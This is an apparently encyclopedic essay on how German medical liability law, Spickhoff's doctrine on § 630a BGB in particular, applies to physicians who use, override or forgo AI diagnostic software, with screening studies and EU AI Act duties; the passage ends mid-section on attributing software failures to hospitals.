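# Andreas Spickhoff on AI diagnostic systems and the physician's standard of care

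## Who is Andreas Spickhoff, and what does German law demand of a physician?

Andreas Spickhoff (born 1962) is a German legal scholar who writes on medical law, especially on when physicians and hospitals must pay damages for harm to a patient. Under German law, that liability depends on fault. As a rule, patients can recover damages only if the physician fell short of a professional standard of care or treated them without valid consent. The standard of care has been set out in § 630a of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) since 2013, and it also applies to physicians who use artificial intelligence. In *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* (2024), Christian Katzenmeier found no special liability rules for AI in medicine, so the general rules applied.

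An AI diagnostic system is software that uses machine learning to suggest or rank findings or diagnoses, while a physician decides. Developers train a system for reading X-rays on many earlier images with known findings. For each new image, the software computes how likely a fracture or a collapsed lung is and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist looks at the image and the marking and writes the report. The Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association, sees part of the benefit of AI in bundling information and relieving staff of repetitive tasks. The legal difficulty starts when the software is wrong and the radiologist follows it, when it is right and the radiologist overrides it, or when a practice has no such software.

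### Spickhoff's writings

Spickhoff taught in Jena from 1996 to 2000, held a chair in Göttingen from 2009 to 2015 and has held one in Munich since, according to the library catalogue KrimDok's entry *Spickhoff, Andreas 1962-*. In Göttingen he was also dean of the law faculty and managing director of the Center for Medical Law, according to the university's page *Prof. Dr. jur. Andreas Spickhoff*. Two of his books share the title *Medizinrecht*. One is a commentary on the statutes of medical law, which he edits and for which he wrote the section on § 630a BGB. Janda reviewed it in *Andreas Spickhoff (Hrsg.), Medizinrecht* (2023). The other is a textbook that Erwin Deutsch began and Spickhoff joined. *Fälle zum Medizin- und Gesundheitsrecht* (Spickhoff and Deuring, 2021) collects cases for students, most of them drawn from court decisions, that the Munich faculty had set as examinations or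 discussed in class. He has also written on medical liability in the weekly law journal *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* (NJW), including in 2002, 2004 and 2017.

Spickhoff's one known title on telemedicine is *Rechtsfragen der grenzüberschreitenden Fernbehandlung* (Spickhoff, 2018), which covers the legal questions of remote treatment across borders. A search found no text of his on AI, software or robotics, but one may still exist, since the search had no complete list of his publications to check. The publication list of Deuring (2024) includes several articles she wrote with Spickhoff, on subjects such as liability for prolonging life and international jurisdiction. None of these articles is about AI.

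His views on liability in general are better documented, because he set them out at length in an article on the reform of medical liability, *Die Reform der Arzthaftung im europäischen Umfeld* (2024). He does not mention AI there. The evidence for his commentary on § 630a is second-hand, based on what other authors cite it for. Any conclusion about AI diagnostic systems drawn from his account is therefore an application of his general doctrine, and he might not agree with it.

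### A statute made out of case law

Spickhoff begins by writing that medical liability was, and in substance still is, almost entirely judge-made law, which the code has hardly altered. Proposals to codify it were old by 2013. Deutsch and Michael Geiger had drafted one in 1982 for the commission that was revising the law of obligations, but the large reform of 2002 left the treatment contract out. The Patients' Rights Act (Patientenrechtegesetz) finally came because the Social Democrats, then in opposition, were pressing for it and the governing parties did not want to hand them a campaign issue. Spickhoff calls the resulting ambition modest and visibly defensive, in that the legislature wrote down what the courts were already doing. He compares the result to the preface of *Max und Moritz*, Wilhelm Busch's children's book, in which the narrator promises to record the two boys' deeds in pictures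 and words.

The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest civil court, takes the same view. Spickhoff quotes its decisions on several of the new sections, in which the judges held that their earlier principles continue unchanged and, in one decision, added that only the label was new.

A court deciding a case about a missed fracture and diagnostic software will therefore find little help in the wording of §§ 630a to 630h, and will turn to decades of decisions about X-ray machines, laboratory results and overlooked findings. Spickhoff thinks the legislature was right not to tighten liability that is already strict by international comparison, since more pressure could push physicians into defensive medicine, meaning tests and procedures done mainly to protect themselves. But he would have liked the legislature to re-examine some of the judge-made rules of proof.

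### Contract and tort

A patient seeking damages usually has two claims. The first arises from the treatment contract, in which the provider promises treatment and the patient promises to pay for it, unless a third party such as a health insurer has to pay (§ 630a(1) BGB). Patients with statutory insurance therefore have a contract too. If the provider breaches a contractual duty, the patient can claim damages under § 280(1) BGB, unless the provider shows that it was not responsible for the breach. The second claim, under § 823(1) BGB, requires no contract. Anyone who unlawfully and either intentionally or negligently injures another person's body or health must compensate the resulting damage.

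Contractual and tort liability differ mainly in who can be held liable. Suppose an employed radiologist overlooks a hip fracture on a hospital patient's X-ray. The patient's contract is normally with the hospital, which is liable for the radiologist's fault as if it were its own (§ 278 BGB). The radiologist has no contract with the patient and is personally liable only in tort. The hospital may also be liable in tort under § 831 BGB, which covers unlawful harm by people it puts to work. It avoids liability under that provision if it can show that it chose and supervised the radiologist with care.

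The scheme fits badly when software replaces the radiologist. Some scholars want to treat an autonomous system as a "digital" assistant and apply § 278 by analogy, so that its user would be liable for its mistakes as for an employee's. They argue that whoever replaces people with machines should not be better off for it. Katzenmeier rejects the analogy because § 278 attributes an assistant's fault to the user, and software cannot be at fault, since even the objective German concept of negligence includes a subjective element of blame. He is more open to applying § 831 by analogy, since it requires only unlawful conduct by the assistant, but he expects little from it in practice. Users cannot influence how an autonomous system behaves, so they will usually be able to show that they did everything required of them.

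How much this dispute matters depends on who makes the decision. Katzenmeier observed that hardly any systems in medicine cause harm directly, because people usually carry out what the AI has decided. The output of an AI diagnostic system, as defined here, always reaches the patient through a physician. The patient can then base a claim on the physician's own breach of duty, without attributing the software's mistake to anyone.

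The standard of care is largely the same whether the patient sues in contract or in tort. Tort law imposes duties not to endanger others more than is unavoidable (Verkehrspflichten), and Katzenmeier writes that in medical cases these coincide almost completely with the contractual duties of treatment and disclosure. A different standard would be hard to justify, because both claims concern the same treatment. If an X-ray was read carefully enough to satisfy the contract, the reading can hardly be careless in tort. The reforms of 2002 removed most of the remaining reasons to prefer one claim over the other. Before then, patients could as a rule obtain compensation for pain and suffering only in tort, while contractual claims had a far longer limitation period. Now both claims cover pain and suffering and have the same limitation period.

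Contractual and tortious liability still differ in structure. Under § 280(1), the ground of liability is the breach of duty itself, and fault need relate only to that breach. Under § 823(1), the injury to body or health is part of the ground of liability, so fault must extend to it. The courts have reduced the difference by requiring the same strict proof of causation up to the injury in contract cases. Spickhoff sees little sense in extending the contractual claim this way, but his objection concerns the proof of causation and does not change the standard of care.

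### What the standard requires

Section 630a(2) BGB requires treatment to follow the generally accepted professional standards that exist at the time, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

German law classifies the treatment contract as a service contract (Dienstvertrag), under which one side owes an effort, and not as a contract for work (Werkvertrag), under which it owes a result. This is the general view, for which other authors cite Spickhoff's commentary on §§ 630a and 630b BGB, and the 2013 Act did not change it. A physician therefore owes careful treatment but not a cure, and a radiologist does not owe a correct diagnosis. If the shadow on an X-ray was so faint that a careful specialist could have missed it, the patient has no claim for a treatment error, however bad the outcome. In his 2024 article, Spickhoff defends fault-based liability against more radical reforms. He argues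 that replacing it with liability for mere causation, or even for the outcome, would take medical liability to a disproportionate extreme, and he notes that hardly anyone still advocates this.

On the usual view, as Buchner summarises it, medicine sets the professional standard and the law adopts it. The BGH describes that standard as the conduct that can be expected of a conscientious and attentive physician in the specific situation, from the professional viewpoint of the specialty. It reflects the state of scientific knowledge and medical experience that is necessary to achieve the aim of the treatment and has proved itself in trials. The judge in a lawsuit will hardly ever know this at first hand, so the court appoints an expert, normally from the defendant's field. For the overlooked hip fracture, another radiologist would tell the court what a careful reader of the image would have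 seen.

Because the standard refers to the specialty, courts apply it objectively, and a physician's personal ability is no excuse. A tired radiologist, or one in the first year of training, owes the patient the same quality of reading as an experienced specialist. A physician who lacks the skill has to pass the case on or call in a colleague, and is at fault for taking it on regardless. A physician with special knowledge beyond the norm of the field, however, has to use it for the patient. The case law on special knowledge developed around what physicians had learned, and does not settle whether the output of an AI diagnostic system counts as such knowledge once the physician has it on the screen.

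The standard depends on the date of treatment as much as on the specialty. The court applies the standard of that day, even if it rules six years later and practice has changed. If a radiologist read an X-ray without software in 2020, that does not become a treatment error merely because most departments have such software in 2026. This protects physicians when a technology changes within months, but it also obliges them to keep up, because each treatment must meet the standard current at the time. The patient has to prove that the physician departed from that standard, as the health insurer AOK explains in a text on treatment errors, subject to the exceptions in § 630h BGB. Determining when a new technology becomes part of the standard is a separate and harder question.

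Finally, the parties may agree on a different standard, which leaves room for new methods. A patient can consent to a procedure that the profession has not yet generally accepted, provided that the physician explains what it is. A practice could also promise more than the standard requires, for instance that two radiologists and an AI diagnostic system will read every mammogram, and would then breach the contract if it left one of them out. Agreements that lower the level of care are restricted. A physician cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for negligent injury to life, body or health (§ 309 No. 7 BGB), so a line in a hospital's admission form disclaiming responsibility for mistakes in AI-assisted readings would be void.

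### The standard and negligence

Section 630a(2) describes what the physician has to do. § 276 BGB governs the formally separate question of whether the physician is to blame for not doing it. Under § 276(2), a person is negligent if they fail to exercise the care required in the relevant area of life ("die im Verkehr erforderliche Sorgfalt"). German lawyers stress the word "required". The care that most colleagues take is strong evidence of what is required, but a whole profession can be careless, and a court may hold that a common practice was not good enough.

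In medical cases, the questions of breach and fault nearly always have the same answer. Because negligence is measured objectively, a radiologist who departs from the standard of the specialty has, as a rule, also failed to exercise the required care. Spickhoff does not discuss how § 630a(2) relates to § 276 in his 2024 article, but two asides fit the view that fault adds little as a separate requirement once the patient has proved a treatment error. The first concerns the presumption in § 280(1), under which the party that breached a duty must show that it was not at fault. Legislators never settled how far this presumption applies to physicians, which Spickhoff attributes to the obviously very small practical importance of allocating the proof of breach and the proof of fault separately. The second concerns an abandoned 1990 European proposal on liability for services, which would have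 required service providers to disprove their fault. He says that fault in that context was probably the same thing as breach of duty. He does not develop these remarks into a theory.

The fault requirement still matters where the user of a machine did nothing wrong. Herbert Zech argued in an expert report for the 73rd Conference of German Jurists (Deutscher Juristentag) that the autonomy of a digital system can itself be a reason to hold its user liable. Katzenmeier replied that this is incompatible with the fault principle of current law. In his view, a user who could not recognise a defect in an autonomous system has not breached the duty of care under §§ 630a(2) and 276 BGB, which he cites together as a single standard. Spickhoff's rejection of liability without fault leads to the same result, although he did not have software in mind when he wrote it. On this view, a patient harmed by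 a hidden defect in an AI diagnostic system would have no claim against a careful physician and would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

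## Does AI change the medical standard, and can it be negligent not to use it?

A diagnostic method becomes part of the medical standard gradually, without a fixed date or official act, as studies show that it works, physicians gain experience with it and the specialty accepts it. For software that finds fractures on X-rays, the studies would have to show that radiologists miss fewer fractures with it than without it. The experience would have to come from ordinary departments, where scanners are older, patients have metal implants and staff soon ignore a program that raises too many false alarms. Acceptance is the hardest to observe, and a court usually learns of it from its medical expert.

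Buchner (2022), in *Artificial intelligence as a challenge for the law*, sees a tension between scientific knowledge, which favours external rules, and practical experience, which favours the individual physician's judgment. Science has gained weight over time, and critics complained of "cookbook medicine" when written guidelines arrived. Buchner sees the same complaint in today's objections to "machine medicine" and thinks it should not matter to medical law, which is concerned only with the right treatment decision. If software decides better than the average physician, the medical standard has to take account of that.

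### How much guidelines count

Guidelines are the closest thing to a written medical standard. Medical societies draw them up, and their umbrella organisation, the AWMF, classifies them by how they were developed. S1 guidelines rest on informal agreement among experts, while S3 guidelines require a systematic review of the evidence and a formal consensus procedure. According to Katzenmeier's *Leitlinien und Multimorbidität*, there were 751 guidelines in June 2014, of which 439 were S1 and only 132 were S3. Katzenmeier considers guidelines at most an indication of the standard, because a particular guideline is not guaranteed to match the current one.

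A Bavarian regional court explained why in *Relevanz von Leitlinien ärztlicher Fachgremien im Arzthaftungsprozess* (LG München II, 2023). A guideline can describe the standard correctly, but an outdated guideline can lag behind the standard, and one that specialists dispute can go beyond it. A physician may even omit an examination that the guideline provides for if it clearly would not yield relevant information in that case. The Landesärztekammer Rheinland-Pfalz, a state medical chamber, tells court experts that departing from a guideline does not in itself make a physician liable, and that a physician who follows one can still be liable. Guidelines are less informative in more unusual cases.

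Buchner is stricter about S3 guidelines. He thinks physicians may not ignore them merely because they trust their own experience more. The two positions are compatible, because a physician can depart from a guideline for reasons specific to the patient's case, but not out of a general dislike of guidelines.

The most likely defect of a guideline, where AI diagnostic systems are concerned, is that it is out of date. If a medical society last revised a guideline in 2023, the fact that it doesn't mention software is weak evidence of the standard at the end of 2026. A recent recommendation to use software would be strong evidence of a duty to use it, but the court's expert would still have to ask whether ordinary departments could have followed the recommendation by the day of treatment.

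Because physicians are judged by the standard of care at the time of treatment, a patient's lawyer proves little by showing that current software marks the tumour on an old X-ray. Justiz NRW's *Leitfaden ärztliche Begutachtung*, a guide for medical experts in North Rhine-Westphalia, reminds them not to judge in hindsight.

### While the system is new

Until an AI diagnostic system is part of the standard, the case law on new methods (Neulandmethoden) applies. Jan Eichelberger, a law professor in Hanover, explains these rules in a chapter of *Der Einsatz von KI & Robotik in der Medizin* (Ruschemeier and Steinrötter, 2024). Using a new method is not in itself a treatment error, because medicine could not otherwise progress in practice. But the physician must compare the method's expected benefits and its foreseeable and suspected drawbacks with standard treatment, and may use it only if the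 comparison justifies doing so for the patient's good. Any extra risk, including risk from inexperience, must be justified by the circumstances of the particular case or by a better prospect of recovery.

The BGH applied these rules in 2006 to Robodoc, a surgical robot from the 1990s that milled the thigh bone for hip prostheses. Robodoc carried out steps that physicians had defined in advance. An AI diagnostic system is less dangerous in that it never touches the patient, but it is harder to assess because nobody programmed the individual steps it takes to reach a result.

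The weighing of risks and benefits therefore depends heavily on how a department uses the software. If a radiologist reads the X-ray before opening the software's markings, the patient still receives everything that standard care offers, and the main added risk is that a false alarm occurs or the radiologist wrongly changes the reading. If the radiologist only skims the images that the software has rated normal, the patient loses part of the standard reading, and the department would need much better evidence to justify that.

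Diagnostic software is a medical device of at least class IIa, as Buchner explains, so an independent testing organisation, the Notified Body, must check that it meets European safety and performance requirements. Once it is certified, physicians may presume that they can use it and need not test its general safety themselves. They must still make the decision for the individual patient, and certification does not prove that radiologists do better with the software than without it.

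Physicians also have to repeat the weighing when new information about risks appears, and stop the treatment if necessary. The BGH required this in 2007 in cases about an epilepsy drug and a catheter for back pain. The chapter in the Ruschemeier and Steinrötter volume cites the textbook by Deutsch and Spickhoff, among others, for the duty to follow a new method closely. A radiology department that followed this rule would reassess its software after a major update, or when its own records showed more missed findings than expected from the manufacturer's studies.

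At this stage nobody is obliged to use the system. In a talk to physicians, *Rechtliche Aspekte des Einsatzes von KI bei der medizinischen Behandlung* (Eichelberger, 2024), Eichelberger said that they may use AI while it is a new method, on the conditions just described, but do not have to.

### When it is one accepted method among several

A system leaves this stage when physicians no longer need a special justification for using it. The case law does not specify how many studies or installations this takes. Consistent results from independent researchers would be a sign, as would routine use in hospitals that did not help develop the software.

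From then on, the choice falls under therapeutic freedom, which means that where several methods are medically defensible, choosing between them is primarily up to the physician. The BGH has held this repeatedly, and the chapter in the Ruschemeier and Steinrötter volume also cites Spickhoff's 2005 commentary on tort law for it. A radiologist could then read with or without the software, and neither would be an error. Therapeutic freedom also limits what hospital managers can demand. In *Leitlinienmedizin und ärztliche Therapiefreiheit*, Tomassone and Wöffen refer to a rule in the profession's model code that physicians may not take instructions from non-physicians on medical decisions. A commercial director could therefore buy the software but not order a radiologist to adopt its findings.

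It is hard to tell which systems have got this far. According to the Bundesärztekammer's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025), it is now standard in diagnostic pathology to examine most tissue samples with molecular methods or mass spectrometry and with AI applications, in addition to the usual image analysis. For brain tumours, however, Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) that, to their knowledge, AI in neuropathology was still mainly experimental and had not reached clinical practice. They did find AI in routine use in radiotherapy, where software outlines the organs that the radiation should spare.

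Both accounts may be right, since neuropathology is a small part of pathology. The Bundesärztekammer may also be using "standard" to mean what laboratories commonly do, which is not quite the term's meaning in § 630a(2) BGB. A court would have to ask about a particular task, such as counting dividing cells in a breast tumour sample, because "AI in pathology" is too broad to count as a method.

### When leaving it out becomes an error

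The physician's freedom to choose between methods ends when one of them is out of date. According to a BGH decision published in 1988, a method is out of date at the latest when newer methods carry less risk, burden patients less or promise better results, and this is essentially undisputed in medical science. A careful physician who keeps up with the field could then justify only the newer method. A modest advantage in one study of an AI diagnostic system would fall well short of this test.

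A physician does not have to use a clearly superior system that they cannot obtain. Eichelberger points out that physicians owe the care that is possible and reasonable in the specific situation, not optimal care. They need not follow every new concept or buy every new device. A rural hospital can therefore take longer than a university hospital to introduce expensive software. But every hospital must offer a minimum level of care and refer patients it cannot treat adequately. If a much better method is already widespread elsewhere, the physician may also have to tell the patient about it.

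How far cost excuses a hospital for not using AI will vary. Software that works on existing digital images may cost far less than a new scanner, which makes the excuse weaker. But the Bundesärztekammer says German hospitals are far behind in digitalisation and have too few common data formats, so even cheap software can be hard to install. Since 2021 a fund financed by the federal and state governments has helped hospitals buy digital technology, so in a few years hospitals will find it harder to use technical backwardness as an excuse.

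Once the hospital owns the system, lack of money is no longer a reason not to use it. According to the chapter in the Ruschemeier and Steinrötter volume, failing to use available medical equipment is often a treatment error. It can be a gross error, meaning a clear breach of established medical rules that seems incomprehensible from an objective medical view.

For example, software can flag suspected brain haemorrhages on CT scans so that the radiologist on night duty can read those scans first. Suppose such software has been shown to work and most emergency departments use it, but a radiologist has switched it off because they dislike AI. If a patient with a haemorrhage then waits two hours in the queue, not using the software would be hard to defend. If the radiologist read the scan immediately and correctly anyway, there would be no harm to compensate.

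### Breast screening as a test

Some of the best evidence for any AI diagnostic system comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, AI software first scored each examination for cancer risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones.

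Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) report on the German PRAIM study, which followed 463,094 women in everyday screening at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and they could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and warned radiologists who were about to pass one it rated highly suspicious.

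The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a 17.6% increase after statistical adjustment. They also called back slightly fewer women for further tests with AI. But because the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The Swedish trial avoids this problem through randomisation, though it tested a different procedure in another country's programme.

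These results largely meet the scientific condition for AI-supported reading to become part of the standard, but they don't show whether fewer women die or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. Screening in Germany is also regulated. Under the rules that governed PRAIM, two physicians had to read each mammogram independently and take it to a consensus conference if either found it suspicious. As long as that rule applies, a German practice cannot adopt the Swedish procedure of having a single physician read the low-risk mammograms, however good the trial was. The PRAIM procedure complies with the rule because it keeps both readers. The rule permits the software but does not require it.

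A radiologist who read without AI and missed a tumour could therefore point to the programme's rules, and a court would probably accept that two careful readings met the standard. But screening rules, like guidelines, do not bind a civil court on the question of negligence, and it could find that the rules were out of date. That would be a bold finding to base on two studies, and an impossible one for a mammogram from 2022, when neither study had appeared.

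### How close is a duty to use AI?

Agkatsev and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that physicians must meet the specialist standard, but that no such standard had yet developed for the use of AI. Until one does, they would judge physicians by objective due diligence. They are right that rules on how to work with the software are missing, but § 630a(2) can still apply to AI. Under that provision, physicians are judged by what a careful specialist would have done, which can come to include using software even without a separate standard for AI. Agkatsev and colleagues also think it highly likely that AI will become standard practice and its use unavoidable.

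Buchner goes further in principle. He expects that physicians will not be able to disregard an intelligent algorithm simply because they feel it restricts their therapeutic freedom, just as they cannot disregard an S3 guideline for that reason. He does not say when this will happen or in which specialties. But he also argues that liability law should act as a brake on AI that enters practice too early, because medicine has seen many apparent innovations whose benefits turned out to be much smaller than their risks.

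Spickhoff's warning about defensive medicine, though it concerned liability in general, supports the same caution. If courts declared a duty to use AI before the evidence was firm, hospitals would have reason to buy software mainly to protect themselves in court. A duty is most plausible, and would probably arise first, for narrow and urgent tasks such as flagging brain haemorrhages, in hospitals that already have a proven system. In breast screening, the programme's rules would probably have to change first.

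## When is it negligent to rely on an AI diagnosis?

A physician who uses an AI diagnostic system has to be careful with the equipment as well as the diagnosis, and the duties concerning equipment are older than AI. According to Katzenmeier, physicians and hospitals must use devices that match the current state of medical science, have qualified staff service them regularly, train themselves in their use, follow the operating instructions exactly and keep checking that the devices work. He thinks the unpredictability of AI makes these duties considerably more demanding. But he also quotes Dieter Giesen, another scholar of medical liability, who wrote that a physician is not a "technician in a doctor's coat". Physicians do not guarantee that a device will work without error.

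### From choosing the system to signing the report

The department first has to choose a certified system that suits its patients. Certification covers only the purpose the manufacturer has specified. If a manufacturer intended its software for X-rays of standing adults, a hospital cannot rely on the certificate when it uses the software on children, or on bedside images of intensive-care patients lying down. The accuracy found in the manufacturer's studies may not hold for these patients either.

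Physicians who use an AI diagnostic system have to learn how to use it. In *Fault–Based Liability for Medical Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of German and Greek law, Maroudas (2024) expects them to know the system's basic functions and the data behind it. A radiologist need not understand the mathematics, but should know which findings the software can detect. A program that detects only lung nodules will not mark a broken rib, so an unmarked image does not rule out other abnormalities.

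Maintaining software mostly means installing updates and bug fixes immediately. Maroudas would have physicians who cannot do this themselves leave it to experts. He considers it a breach of duty for physicians to keep using the system in treatment once they have evidence of a possible malfunction. An employed radiologist usually has no control over updates. If the hospital fails to install one and a tumour goes unnoticed as a result, the hospital may be liable even though the radiologist read the image carefully.

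Finally, the physician has to check whether the output is plausible and make the decision personally. Maroudas argues that this is because AI still plays an auxiliary role in medicine. The law of service contracts also supports this requirement, since a person who owes a service must, in case of doubt, perform it in person (§ 613 BGB). A radiologist who signs the software's draft report without looking at the X-ray has not performed the service in person.

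### A chest X-ray with a possible tumour

Suppose a radiologist uses certified software that marks suspected tumours to read the chest X-ray of a 60-year-old man with a persistent cough. The software can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can follow or override it. In all four cases, the court would ask what a careful radiologist would have done at the time with the same image and output. Under the fault-based liability that Spickhoff defends, the radiologist does not owe a correct result.

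**The software is right and the radiologist follows it.** The software marks a shadow in the left lung, the radiologist agrees and orders a CT scan, and the patient turns out to have cancer. If the patient's lung collapses when another physician takes a tissue sample, the collapse does not make the radiologist negligent, because it is a known risk of a necessary procedure. The radiologist could still be negligent for checking only the marked area and missing a second tumour that a careful colleague would have seen.

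**The software is right and the radiologist overrides it.** Now the radiologist takes the same shadow for a rib crossing a blood vessel, and a year later the cancer has spread. The radiologist may still have had a good reason to override the software, such as an X-ray from five years earlier that showed the same shadow unchanged. Misreading available findings is a diagnostic error, which courts are slow to treat as a breach of duty. They are stricter if the physician failed to gather findings by omitting a medically required examination. If a careful specialist would have ordered a CT scan to settle the doubt, the radiologist was negligent not to order one.

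A radiologist working without the software might be excused for missing a very faint shadow. But if the software has marked the shadow, the radiologist has a specific reason to look again, and dismissing the marking without a second look would be careless.

**The software is wrong and the radiologist follows it.** The man has a tumour, the software marks nothing and the radiologist reports a normal chest. This is negligent if a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour without software, because a missing marking does not lower the standard of care. If the tumour was too faint for a careful radiologist to see, there is no treatment error. The software can also mark a harmless scar. Ordering a CT scan would then usually be defensible, but operating based on the marking alone would not.

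**The software is wrong and the radiologist overrides it.** The software marks nothing, but the radiologist notices a shadow, orders a CT scan and finds the tumour. Normally nobody is harmed. Even if the patient has a severe allergic reaction to the contrast agent, the scan was justified as long as the shadow was suspicious enough to require it. A radiologist who ignores every marking on principle will sometimes be right. Ignoring them all is careless, but a patient who suffers no harm from it has no claim for damages.

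### How much checking can the law demand?

Radiologists can compare an AI system's marking with the image, but they cannot follow the computation that produced the marking. Maroudas cites Herbert Zech and Isabelle Hünefeld for the view that this opacity may limit what the law can require of a careful physician. That seems right, since it makes little sense to blame a radiologist for failing to reconstruct a computation that even the developers cannot explain.

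Even when a program's reasoning is opaque, the physician can sometimes check its result. If the program marks a spot on an X-ray, the physician can look at the spot. It is much harder to check a 12% risk of lung cancer within six years that the program computed from an apparently normal X-ray. The physician can make sure that the image belongs to the right patient, that the patient resembles the people in the program's studies and that the figure is plausible given how much the patient smokes. Another test may help, but if none exists, the physician can do little more than decide how much weight to give the figure.

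A different problem arises when the software is better than the physician. Wagner, Caspers and colleagues (2026), in *KI in der radiologischen Diagnostik*, describe the hope that software will reduce physicians' workload and make them more efficient by pointing out possible findings. One argument against a duty to re-check everything is that radiologists would save no time and might harm patients by sometimes replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

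A radiologist who misses more tumours than the software can still catch some that the software misses. Suppose the software misses 5 of every 100 tumours and the radiologist misses 15. If the radiologist copies the software, both miss 5. If the radiologist reads independently and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will miss the same tumour in fewer than 1 of 100 cases (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075). The second reading is still worth something in practice, but the gain would be smaller because faint tumours are hard for both to detect, and following up every suspicion from either reader would lead to more false alarms.

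It is worth less if the radiologist has stopped reading independently. In their book, Wagner and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much, and the danger that physicians lose skills over the years. They also warn that self-learning systems can make strange errors. A physician who still looks at the image has a chance of noticing those.

The objection to full re-checking is therefore a strong argument against duplicating work, such as measuring every nodule again by hand, but a weak one for not looking at the X-ray at all. How much a radiologist may leave to the software should depend on what studies have tested. If a trial shows that patients do just as well when physicians omit a particular step, a court has little reason to insist on that step. A high accuracy score for the software alone would not show this, because it does not measure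 what happens when physicians stop checking.

### How people judge a physician who overrides AI

The court's medical expert would strongly influence whether an override counted as negligent. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how physicians and laypeople judge such decisions. They recruited 2,291 US adults, 2,283 German adults and 387 German physicians online in 2023 and 2024, and analysed the answers of the 1,202, 1,358 and 248 who finished and passed the attention checks.

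Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and her physician either followed or rejected the recommendation. Ella was harmed in every version. The researchers asked laypeople to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit, and physicians to imagine being medical experts in one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

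| Average rating | Standard dose advised, followed | Standard dose advised, rejected | Non-standard dose advised, followed | Non-standard dose advised, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to follow standard advice than to reject it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, whether the physician followed the advice made no significant difference to how reasonable they judged the decision. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability does not necessarily deter physicians from using AI, and that physicians have a strong incentive to follow standard recommendations.

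The evidence from the German physicians is less clear than the evidence from the laypeople. The physicians generally preferred following AI to rejecting it, but the study did not find that this preference depended significantly on whether the advice was standard. With about 60 physicians per version, it could easily have missed such an effect. The physicians all came from four university hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts.

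The ratings do not settle the legal question. Participants judged whether careful colleagues *could* have acted in the same way, but negligence under § 276 BGB depends on what care was *required*, which a judge has to decide for a particular patient. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average found even the lowest-rated decision acceptable. In German law, a physician who chooses a non-standard dose must also meet the special conditions for departing from the medical standard, however reasonable the choice looks to others. The experiment's scenario was about treatment, so for the chest X-ray it suggests only that an expert may be harder on a radiologist who dismissed a marking, especially when ordinary practice would also have called for a CT scan.

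### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will turn several of the duties of care into written rules for "deployers". The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The deployer will usually be the hospital or a radiologist who runs a practice, not an employed radiologist.

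Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any automatic system logs under their control for at least six months.

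Most AI diagnostic systems are high-risk because they are medical devices that a Notified Body must assess, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But Article 26 does not yet apply to them. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

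The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission has proposed a reform of medical device law that would limit how far the AI Act applies to such devices. In its *Vorschläge zur Regulierung von Medizinprodukten mit KI* (2026), the Bundesärztekammer insists that human oversight and the deployers' duties be kept, either in the AI Act or in the medical devices regulation.

A breach of Article 26 would not automatically make a hospital liable to a patient, since the Act contains no rules on civil liability, as Maroudas points out. But a court could treat the breach as evidence of negligence. Separately, § 823(2) BGB allows claims against anyone who culpably breaches a statute intended to protect others. In *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*, van Hövell (2026) lists the breach of a protective statute among the grounds of liability for AI. The AI Act's stated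 aim of protecting health supports applying § 823(2) to Article 26, at least for the duties that directly concern patient safety.

Even then, the breach must have caused the harm. A hospital that deletes its logs after three months violates Article 26, but the deletion would not cause a radiologist to miss a tumour. Putting untrained staff in charge of the software, however, could well explain why nobody noticed a mistake. Using untrained staff would also be negligent under the existing duty to train people in the use of medical equipment.

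### Can the software's failure count as the hospital's?

A hidden defect can make the software fail even when everyone has taken proper care. The hospital could still be liable if § 278 BGB, which covers human assistants, were applied to software by analogy. Gunther Teubner and Jan-Erik Schirmer support this analogy, and Philipp Hacker supports it for fully autonomous systems.

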